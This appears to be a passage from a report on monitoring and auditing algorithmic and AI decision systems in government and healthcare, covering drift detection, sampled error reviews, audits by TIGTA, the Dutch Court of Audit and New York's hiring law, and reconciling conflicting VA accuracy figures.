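To tell whether the cases have changed or the system has become worse, the agency applies the current error rates to the baseline mix of 80% easy and 20% difficult cases. The result is 1.7% if only the cases have changed and 2.5% if the system has become worse. Applicants are harmed equally in both situations, but retraining the system to fix a fault that doesn't exist won't help them. The agency needs about 325 difficult cases to distinguish an error rate of 8.1% from one of 12.1%. Collecting them takes four months with a simple random sample, or less if the agency samples difficult cases separately.

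*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while their relationship to the right answer stays the same, for example when more self-employed people apply. Label shift is a change in how common each right answer is, for example when a factory closes and more applicants are entitled. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. If parliament raises the income limit, some applications now have a different right answer, and an unchanged system will start to make mistakes.

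Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because the agency has the inputs for every application and needs no reviewers. But they are weak evidence of harm. Suppose the share of applicants under 30 rises from 20.0% to 20.8%. With 40,000 applications a month, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, so a statistical test would find the change significant. But even if the system erred twice as often on these applicants as on others, the overall error rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. A change in the law could cause far more errors without changing the inputs.

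#### A risk score for American veterans

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) shows how the usual measures can miss a decline in an algorithm's performance. It examines the US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score, which predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The score covers more than 5 million veterans, and staff treat patients in the top tenth of scores as high-risk. The researchers recalculated past scores with the original formula and compared them with what happened to the patients.

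| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Share of those patients whom the score had flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Share of flagged patients who were admitted or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The figure in the last row fell by four percentage points, and Kolla and colleagues estimate that the score wrongly flagged 18,288 more patients. Accuracy and the AUC, a standard measure of how well a score ranks patients by risk, did not change, so a team that watched only these two figures would have missed the drop. A quality measure based on the score, the share of high-risk patients who received a palliative care visit, also looked steady, at 2.9% for the 2018 scores and 2.8% for the 2020 scores. But the share of those recipients whom the score had wrongly flagged rose from 61% to 69%.

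Most of the decline appears to come from a change in the cases. The score always flags a tenth of patients, so if fewer patients are admitted or die, more of the flags must be wrong. If the score had still caught 48% of these patients, the fall in their share from 3.8% to 3.0% would alone have lowered the last row to about 14.4%, very close to the actual figure. Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 inputs had shifted, mainly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they count these shifts as contributing to the decline. But when they retrained the model without those inputs, the decline was no smaller. Quarantine measures also kept people out of hospital, so the lower number of admissions doesn't mean that veterans were healthier.

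The researchers found this decline afterwards, and their paper does not establish what the health service's own staff had noticed at the time.

### While the correct answers are delayed

A 90-day outcome can't reveal a fault until at least 90 days after the decision. The benefits agency has shorter delays, but a careful review can take weeks and an appeal months. In the meantime, *TRIAGE* recommends watching the distribution of predicted risks, the model's confidence and the inputs, and periodically retesting the model on newly collected cases.

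The number of refusals is probably the agency's most useful early indicator. If the system handles 40,000 applications a month and each has a 10% chance of refusal, it will refuse about 4,000 people a month, with a standard error of 60. Suppose an update makes it refuse another 320 eligible applicants a month. The count rises to 4,320, more than five standard errors above normal, so the agency can see the change in the first month. The chart of 400 reviewed decisions would take a year on average to detect the resulting overall error rate of 2.5%.

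The actual number of refusals varies more than this calculation assumes, because the season and the economy affect who applies, so the agency should set the limits from the variation in past months. The count also can't show whether the additional refusals are wrong, and it won't change if the system starts to refuse 320 more eligible people and approve 320 more ineligible ones. A sudden rise is a good reason to review more refusals immediately, but the agency shouldn't review fewer just because the count is steady.

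Even simpler counts can reveal serious failures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 image-processing algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly number of runs fell to zero for two of them. One, which normally ran about 29 times a week, stopped receiving scans after somebody changed a text description in the scanner's data. The other stopped receiving them after a change in the technical architecture. Staff noticed both failures through a weekly email and control charts. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists.

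A third problem took longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on images from new CT scanners. Specialists then had to do the work from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5% because it included earlier months with fewer failures. Specialists reported individual failures, but each looked like a separate problem. The team did not find the common cause, very large images and thin slices, until its annual review. All three failures produced no usable output. Counting runs would not have revealed an algorithm that kept running but outlined the wrong artery.

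An early result can also be used in place of a late one. Dolin and colleagues mention using readmission within 30 days as a substitute for readmission within 90 days, but warn that such substitutes are imprecise and may become less reliable over time. An agency that uses early appeal results this way has to allow the same amount of time for appeals against each month's decisions. If only half of successful appeals are settled within 60 days, the latest months will always seem to have fewer errors than older ones. The agency can avoid this by counting only appeals that succeed within 60 days of the decision.

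### When acting on a prediction erases the outcome

Sometimes an organisation never learns whether a prediction was correct, because it acted on the prediction. Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, each with a 30% risk of readmission, and a nurse visits them all. If the visits prevent half of the readmissions, 150 patients return instead of 300. The model appears to be right about only 15% of the patients it flags, although its risk estimate was correct and the visits worked. A control chart would raise an alarm. If the hospital retrained the model on these results, the model would rate similar patients as low-risk, and they might lose the visits that lower their risk. Dolin and colleagues list this feedback loop among the causes of concept drift.

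The hospital can measure the true risk only among flagged patients who did not get a visit. If it has nurses for 900 of the 1,000, it can choose at random the 100 who go without. If 30 of those are readmitted, the estimated risk is 30%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 40%, which rules out 15%. When there are enough nurses for everybody, withholding visits to test the model is much harder to defend. The hospital may then be unable to measure the model's accuracy directly and have to check instead that the visits still reach patients whom doctors independently judge to be at risk.

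Automation can also remove the people who used to supply the correct answer. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a system that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find reporting mistakes through discrepancy audits, which depend on radiologists taking part in the reporting, so these audits are no longer available once no radiologist reads the cleared images. The article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images.

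A reviewer can still work out from the benefits agency's file whether a refused applicant was entitled, but nobody will ever know whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

### The case for statistically valid monitoring in digital health

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals mostly monitor AI by hand, sporadically and after something has gone wrong. They want monitoring to consist of formal tests with known rates of false alarms and missed changes. Their proposal has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed since release, and the second tests whether the model performs worse, in one of these ways:

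| Test | Question | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance deviation | Has performance fallen by more than a tolerated amount since the baseline? | Correct answers from both periods |
| Specification threshold | Is performance now below a fixed minimum? | Correct answers from the current period |
| Prediction correctness | Has the pattern of right and wrong predictions across different kinds of patient changed? | Correct answers and patient data from both periods |

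The first test requires more errors to signal a rise than a control chart does, because it allows for a tolerated increase. Suppose the agency found 7 errors in 400 decisions at the baseline and wants to know whether the error rate has since risen by more than one percentage point. It would need to find about 20 errors in a new sample of 400 to conclude this at the 5% level, because both estimates of the error rate are uncertain. The third test can detect a fault that harms one group while the average stays the same, but it needs more data, particularly when the model has many inputs.

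The guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold. The tests assume that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, which is false if one faulty scanner affects a whole ward or if conditions change during the period. The test for covariate shift assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers has not changed, and Dolin and colleagues say this usually can't be verified without a separate test. They also point to methods for controlling false alarms when many tests run at once. Their proposal covers models that predict or classify, but not language models or agents. The main obstacle is the shortage of correct answers, which they describe as an open problem at every stage.

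To show how rare good monitoring is, Dolin and colleagues state that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release. The figure comes from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues. The review's title refers to "reporting gaps", so the 9% may count only published plans, and some manufacturers may have unpublished ones. FDA documents also omit other information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that a large proportion of the agency's decision summaries lacked even basic details such as the study design. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* credits the 9% figure to Dolin and colleagues rather than to the review, and describes it as a share of all FDA-approved healthcare AI models.

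The share of tools that deteriorate is also uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found worse performance over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that this is not the share of pathology tools whose performance will decline in use.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, says that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Hospitals need their own plans too, because a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has bought a new scanner. According to a survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no way to detect drift continuously.

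## Auditing the system and the people who run it

The people who produce the benefits agency's figures about its system have an interest in the results. The manager who bought the system would like a low error rate, and the reviewers may report to her. An audit therefore has to check the monitoring as well as the system. The auditors agree on a scope and criteria, obtain access, collect evidence, run their own tests and report their findings. They return later to check whether the agency has acted on them.

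### Scope and criteria

The scope is the list of things the auditors will examine. If it is too narrow, even a correct conclusion can mislead readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, calls this an abstraction error, in which the auditor examines one component and treats the result as a judgement on the whole. An audit of the agency's model alone would leave out the software that scans applicants' letters, the caseworkers who confirm refusals and the supplier's updates.

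The scope also has to specify which uses of the system the audit covers. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that an audit may cover only reasonable use of a model, and somebody then has to decide what is reasonable. Suppose caseworkers start using the agency's risk score to choose whom to interview, although it wasn't designed for that. The supplier may call this misuse, but it affects applicants, so the agency's auditors should include it.

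Criteria need to be specific enough for two auditors to reach the same answer. "Adequate monitoring" is too vague. The agency's auditors might use criteria like these.

| Criterion | Evidence | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers score at least 200 randomly drawn refusals a month | List of decisions, the random number generator's starting number, review records | Nobody can reproduce the draw for March |
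| Staff test every change to the model or its rules before it goes live | Change log, file dates, test results | Four of 30 changes have no test results |
| Only current staff who need to can alter the system | List of accounts, compared with the payroll | Two accounts belong to people who have left |
| Every crossed threshold leads to the planned action | Monthly charts, messages, decisions | Nobody investigated the alarm in June |

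Some audit criteria should come from outside the agency. If the agency's policy is to review ten refusals a month, an auditor who checks only whether staff follow the policy will pass the agency even if ten is too few. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors be able to define their own measures and criteria, not just validate those a company has chosen.

### Access and evidence

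How much the auditors can find out depends on their access. The first three columns of the table below follow Vadlamani and colleagues, and the last applies them to the benefits agency.

| Access | What the auditor sees | Who typically has it | A question it can answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Outside researchers, users | Do similar applicants get different answers? |
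| Grey-box | Also documents and test methods, with some controlled testing | Trusted third parties, some regulators | Did the agency test the version it now uses? |
| White-box | Also the model, its training data and how the developer built it | Internal teams, some regulators | Did a fault in the training data cause this error? |

A supplier may refuse white-box access to protect its trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, although the auditors would then need a way to check the summary. An agency should obtain the right to audit before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power. Canada's peer review also takes place before launch, when there are no monitoring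 records to examine.

Audit evidence varies in strength. If a caseworker says she reads every file before confirming a refusal, the auditors have only her word. A written procedure proves only that somebody intended her to read them. The software's log is stronger evidence. If it records that she confirmed 60 refusals in ten minutes, she cannot have read the files. The auditors should extract such logs themselves where possible, since the people under audit could leave out days that reflect badly on them.

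### Testing the system independently

The auditors should also test the system directly. They first need to confirm that they are testing the version that decides real cases. If they have access to the files, they can compare the hashes of the tested and live versions. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the auditors may have to rely on the supplier's statement about which version is in use, and they should disclose this in their report.

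Suppose applicants who are paid twice a month have complained about wrong refusals. The auditors write 200 pairs of invented applications. The two applications in each pair are identical, except that one shows the month's pay on a single payslip and the other splits it between two. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair with different decisions proves that splitting the pay can change the decision.

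A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the auditors also have to check which applicant each difference favours. If the decisions differ in 12 pairs and the applicant with two payslips loses every time, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result, in either direction, only about once in 2,048 tries. The test doesn't show how many real applicants lose out. To estimate that, the auditors would have to count the applicants with two payslips and review a random sample of their cases.

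As in testing before release, some of the invented applications should go through the ordinary channel, with the agency's permission. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal as an example of a manipulated test. The company's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, the IRS, examined what one of the agency's chatbots told taxpayers. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that TIGTA identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or did not recognise what the taxpayer had typed. These findings are useful for correcting the chatbot, but they are not an error rate.

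### Checking the monitoring

TIGTA also examined how the IRS measured its chatbots' performance. Bramwell reports that TIGTA found the data unreliable, which limited the IRS's ability to tell whether the chatbots were working effectively. An organisation with unreliable performance data may produce reports for years without knowing how good its system is.

At the benefits agency, the auditors would first check whether the list of decisions that reviewers sample from is complete. They would take case numbers from a record that somebody else keeps, such as the mail room's record of refusal letters, and look up each one in the list. Starting from the list instead would confirm that the decisions on it were real but would not reveal missing ones. If the list leaves out 100 of the month's 4,000 refusals, a random sample of 120 letters has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing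 cases. If both records are electronic, a computer can compare all 4,000.

The auditors then repeat the random draw, using the starting number that the agency saved. If they get different files from the ones the reviewers scored, somebody has replaced some of the files in the original sample.

Next, the auditors re-score files that the reviewers have already scored, without seeing the earlier answers. In a year, the reviewers scored 2,400 refusals and judged 192 (8%) wrong. Suppose the auditors randomly select half of the refusals that the reviewers judged wrong and a twelfth of those they judged right.

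| Reviewers' judgement | Refusals | Re-scored by auditors | Wrong according to auditors | Projected to all refusals in the row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 192 | 96 | 92 | 184 |
| Right | 2,208 | 184 | 6 | 72 |
| Total | 2,400 | 280 | 98 | 256 |

The projected error rate is 256 out of 2,400, or 10.7%, instead of 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the six errors in the second row. The 95% Wilson interval for 6 out of 184 is 1.5% to 6.9%, which puts the error rate for the 2,400 refusals between about 9% and 14%. The reviewers have therefore probably been too lenient. The audit took 140 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for the original reviews.

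The auditors may be wrong where they disagree with the reviewers. Only ten files are in dispute, so the two sides can check each one against the written standard before the auditors settle on a figure. Some may be cases on which competent reviewers can differ.

If the reviewers have always missed about 28% of errors, the control chart's baseline is too low by a similar proportion, but the chart can still detect a rise. If the reviewers grow more lenient over time, a real increase in errors may look like a steady rate. The auditors should therefore spread the re-scored files over the whole year and compare the share of errors missed in the early months with the share missed in the late ones.

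The auditors should also check whether anyone has adjusted the scores. The agency investigates when more than 22 of a month's 200 refusals are wrong. If four months ended with 21 or 22 errors and none with 23, the auditors should compare the reviewers' locked first answers with the final ones. Any changes may have an innocent explanation, such as a senior reviewer settling borderline cases, but the reasons for them should be on file.

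Finally, the auditors trace each alarm from the chart to the person responsible for responding, and check what that person did. If there were no alarms, they can test the process by adding errors to a copy of one month's results. In a typical month 16 of 200 sampled refusals are wrong, and the chart's limit is 28, so the auditors add 12 errors and check whether the software raises the alarm. They also check whether anybody receives the message, because in some organisations it will go to the mailbox of a former employee.

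### Findings, response and follow-up

A useful finding explains which criterion the agency failed, what the auditors observed, why it happened and what harm it did. For the lenient reviewers, it might read like this:

- Criterion: reviewers judge each case without knowing the system's decision.
- Observation: the refusal letter was still in the file in 70 of the 280 cases.
- Likely cause: the software that hides the decision doesn't recognise scanned letters.
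- Effect: the agency reported 3,840 wrong refusals for the year, when the number was probably nearer 5,120.

The recommendation would be to remove the letters and re-examine past refusals, because correcting the statistics would not help the other 1,280 people.

The agency should see the draft and be able to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues include this among their principles, provided the company can't unduly influence the conclusions. Keeping each draft and recording who requested every change is a simple safeguard against such influence. The agency's formal response should then accept or reject each recommendation, and give a named person and a date for each one it accepts.

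An agency that agrees to an audit's recommendations still has to carry them out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the IRS's use of AI in March 2026 and publishes the status of each recommendation. It still lists some as open although the IRS has agreed to them, and it will update them when the IRS sends a progress letter due in autumn 2026. Public trackers can be confusing. The entry for an earlier audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), on using AI to select tax cases for examination, lists three recommendations but says six are still open.

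The benefits agency's auditors should re-score a fresh sample of files before they close the finding about refusal letters, even if someone has updated the software. If they found no missed errors in about 300 refusals that reviewers had passed, the 3/n rule would support a claim that reviewers now miss errors in fewer than 1% of such files.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or people's use of the model changes. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions end. The benefits agency's audit might hold only for one version of the model and the current reviewing instructions. Matters that change slowly, such as management, can wait for a periodic audit, but a new release or a serious incident should trigger an extra one.

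### Five tax systems in the United States

TIGTA's 2026 audit relied largely on documents and interviews. It covered five systems that help the IRS decide which cases its staff should work on. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that all five were in use and counted as high-impact. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, high-impact systems need a documented impact assessment that covers their purpose, the quality of their data and their possible effects.

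TIGTA found no documented impact assessment for two of the five systems. The IRS had assessed the other three, but under guidance older than the memorandum. When TIGTA asked for evidence that staff had tested the data, it found detailed testing documents for one system and none for the other four.

According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, IRS managers told TIGTA that they had checked whether the data were suitable but had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks. Without a record, an auditor can't distinguish a careful test from a careless one, and a new employee can't repeat it. Caution was also warranted because all five systems take data from an internal warehouse whose web page, ExecutiveGov reports, includes advice not to rely on its data in place of the original sources for operational decisions.

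Four of the five AI systems TIGTA examined lacked such documents, but that rate may not hold across the IRS, which listed 225 uses of AI in December 2025. The five systems do similar work, and even if TIGTA had picked them at random, the result would be consistent with an overall rate anywhere from 38% to 96%. The published findings also cover whether the IRS could document its checks, not how often the five systems pick the wrong cases.

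The IRS agreed with both recommendations. It introduced standard data-quality procedures in July 2026 and promised to complete the impact assessments by November, seven months after the memorandum's April 2026 deadline. The memorandum requires agencies to safely stop using AI that doesn't meet the requirements. In its defence, the responsible IRS office said that in July it had still not received guidance from the Treasury Department. The IRS now also has its own policy calling for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, and a later audit can test compliance with it.

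### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) began earlier and had to develop its own audit framework for *Understanding algorithms* (2021), because the government had no common set of basic requirements. It consulted many government organisations while developing the framework. The table of contents of its 2022 follow-up report, published in Dutch, lists five areas of assessment: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

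The court then applied the framework to nine algorithms, each at a different organisation. As it explains in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it chose systems in current use that had a large effect on people or a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a range of subjects and types, from simple to complex. The selection was targeted, so the results can't be generalised to the whole government.

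| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
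| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed: no agreement with the contractor on responsibilities |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses passport photographs | Failed: the same gap, and no way to verify the algorithm's results independently |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Failed: weak IT controls |
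| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

The failures had more to do with management than with the algorithms' complexity. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone with unauthorised access could corrupt the data, and testing the model beforehand would not reveal this risk. Any agency that buys its system could also face the outsourcing problem found at the passport office, which could not check for itself whether the algorithm judged photographs correctly, even though wrong judgements could lead to discrimination.

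The court recognised that switching an algorithm off can also carry risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The summary of the audit gives no error rates for the nine algorithms, so "met all requirements" means only that the controls were in order.

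The state secretary for digitisation acted at once and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But the court's news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. An audit office can report a problem to parliament but depends on a minister to make the organisation fix it.

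In October 2024 the court published a wider count, covered in DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, and it had not properly assessed the dangers of around half of them. Only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. The court also still examines three algorithms a year more closely, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). At that pace it would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024, so most systems will depend on internal or hired auditors.

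### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried to get private companies to commission audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. The city can fine employers who don't comply.

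According to *Null Compliance* (2024), these audits measure only disparate impact, a difference in how often the tool selects people from different groups, and only by race and gender. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold that American regulators have long used as a warning sign. A tool that picked candidates at random would probably score close to 100%, even though it would be useless for finding good employees.

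Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some of the other companies may have broken the law and some may not use a tool it covers, but an outsider can't tell which.

The New York State Comptroller audited how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The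 compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17. The department might successfully dispute some of these potential breaches, but the difference is too large to attribute to a few borderline cases.

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants then often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. An enforcement office that waits for complaints is therefore least likely to hear about employers that hide their use of AI. It could instead pick employers at random and ask what software they use, with a penalty for false answers.

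The Comptroller has found a similar weakness in the city's own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That may be progress, but, as in California, a longer list can still be incomplete.

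### Four levels of assurance

An audit in which the auditor only read documents that the company selected can justify much less confidence than one in which the auditor examined the company's computers and interviewed its staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. They intend the levels for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

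| Level | What the auditors do | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and report mainly on a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
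| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted, and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Do the same, and can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. They would also cover systems that a company uses only internally, since these can do harm too. Auditors may need to see how the company trains its models, how it allocates computing power and how its managers make decisions about safety.

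Ruling out deception is much harder than finding no sign of it. A company could show the auditors one model and run another, or keep a second set of records. At the highest level, the auditors would need to confirm, without relying on the company's word, that the model they tested is the one in use and that no relevant computers or documents are missing. No practical methods for this exist yet, and Brundage and colleagues want governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for research and trials. This level may be unnecessary for most purposes. It would matter most where a company has a strong motive to cheat and a hidden fault could do enormous damage.

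The proposal has more than 40 contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or insure against their failures, and might gain from a larger market for audits. The case for mandatory audits therefore needs a close look, but the central idea doesn't depend on that case. The benefits agency could apply the idea by adding a paragraph to each audit report that lists what the auditors checked themselves and what they took on trust.

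### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Private auditors usually need the organisations they audit as customers, unlike TIGTA, the Netherlands Court of Audit and the New York State Comptroller. If a developer pays for the audit, chooses the auditor and controls the report, an auditor that finds serious faults may lose the next contract, and the public may never read its findings. Brundage and colleagues note that developers generally give outsiders access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

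Their proposed remedies deal with different parts of the problem, and each has limits. The last column is a judgement about those limits.

| Problem | Proposed remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor depends on the client's money | Disclosure of financial ties, and new ways of paying auditors | Disclosure reveals the dependence without ending it, and new payment models need a funder |
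| Companies shop for a lenient auditor | Standard terms of engagement, and accreditation of auditors | An accredited auditor can still be lenient |
| Auditors hope for a job with the company, or have just left one | Waiting periods before people move in either direction | Fewer experts are available in a field that already has too few |
| The company softens or withholds bad findings | A standard structure for reports, with a full version for the board and sometimes for regulators | Outsiders can't compare a public summary with the full report |

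A shared fund could address the first two problems. Developers would pay into it according to their size, and an independent body would assign the auditors, so no auditor would need to please a particular company. But that body would become powerful, and developers would have a strong incentive to influence its appointments.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also recommend legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. Without this protection, a company could threaten to sue over a test it had not authorised.

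Companies need a reason to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for uses such as health and defence, and clarify which AI risks insurers must cover. An insurer that has to pay for failures has reason to want a strict auditor. This incentive is stronger for accidents that lead to large claims than for wrongful refusals of small benefits, because most victims of those refusals will never sue.

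Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their bias audits, but an employer that decides the law doesn't cover its software publishes nothing, and few people will notice. A duty to publish works better if the employer must also register every tool it uses, including those it considers exempt, and give its reasons for any exemption it claims.

The benefits agency can arrange a fairly independent audit without waiting for new institutions. A committee outside the benefits department, or the national audit office, should choose the auditor, and the supplier should have no say. A single non-renewable term of, say, four years removes the auditor's hope of another contract. The agreement should fix the publication date before anyone knows the results, and let the auditor publish its own statement if the agency omits or misdescribes a finding.

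## Reconciling conflicting results and acting on them

An organisation that checks its decisions in several ways will sometimes get results that seem to conflict. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has this problem with Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers and summarises evidence for disability claims. VA's sampled reviews put the accuracy of claims decisions at nearly 94% in April 2026, the highest figure in two years. But according to its appeal data, reviewers have been sending back a growing share of decisions since 2021. VA needs to know why the figures differ before it can decide whether to repair the tool, restrict it or leave it alone.

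### Two figures for veterans' claims

VA introduced the tool in December 2021 and uses it only for certain medical conditions. According to an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, published by KSL, the tool collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, writes a summary, and orders a medical examination if it finds too little evidence. A VA employee then decides the claim, using the summary as a reference. If the file arrives without a necessary examination, VA has failed in its legal duty to help the veteran gather evidence.

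*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that VA employees blame the agency's automation tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, but the VA's press secretary said there was no evidence that the tool causes errors.

| | Sampled review | Appeal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Nearly 94% accurate over 12 months; the target is 96% | Share sent back rose from 23% to 35% between fiscal years 2021 and 2026; evidence errors rose from 66,000 to over 329,000 |
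| Population | Approvals and denials | Decisions that veterans asked a senior reviewer to re-examine |
| Definition of error | A wrong decision on a condition | A disagreement with the decision, or a failure to collect evidence |
| Denominator | Conditions in the sample | Decisions reviewed on appeal (for the share); none (for the number of errors) |
| Selection | By chance | By veterans |
| Attribution | Human and automated errors not separated | Human and automated errors not separated |

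VA says reviewers found more errors because veterans appealed four times as many denials in 2026 as in 2020. The reporters replied that the share of decisions sent back had also risen, which a larger number of appeals does not explain by itself.

### Comparing the figures step by step

The rows of the table can serve as a checklist for any two figures that conflict, starting with the populations they cover. Hennings (2026), in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, counts 283,975 of these appeals, called higher-level reviews, in fiscal year 2025. If reviewers sent back 35% of them, they returned about 99,000 decisions, or roughly 3% of the 3 million claims VA completed that year. The appeal data therefore don't contradict an accuracy of 94%. Both trends could also be real if VA's approvals became more accurate while its denials became less so. VA could test this by publishing the accuracy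 of denials separately.

Some kinds of decision are much less accurate than the average. The VA inspector general's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates, from a sample, that there was at least one error in about 34% of cases in which staff proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's compensation.

The definition of an error matters just as much. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers a different, rule-based VA system that grants benefits to survivors. At least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete list of evidence, but the evidence supported most of the grants. At least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments. WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*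 (2026) uses the first figure in its headline, where readers could easily mistake it for the share of families who got the wrong decision.

The next step is to compare denominators. The Veterans Benefits Administration's *Detailed Claims Data* gave two 12-month accuracy rates in 2025, 93.06% by condition and 81.11% by claim. A claim often covers several conditions, and one mistake makes the whole claim wrong. If three conditions each have an independent 93% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.93³, or about 80%. VA's statement that accuracy is above 90% is therefore compatible with an error in nearly one claim in five.

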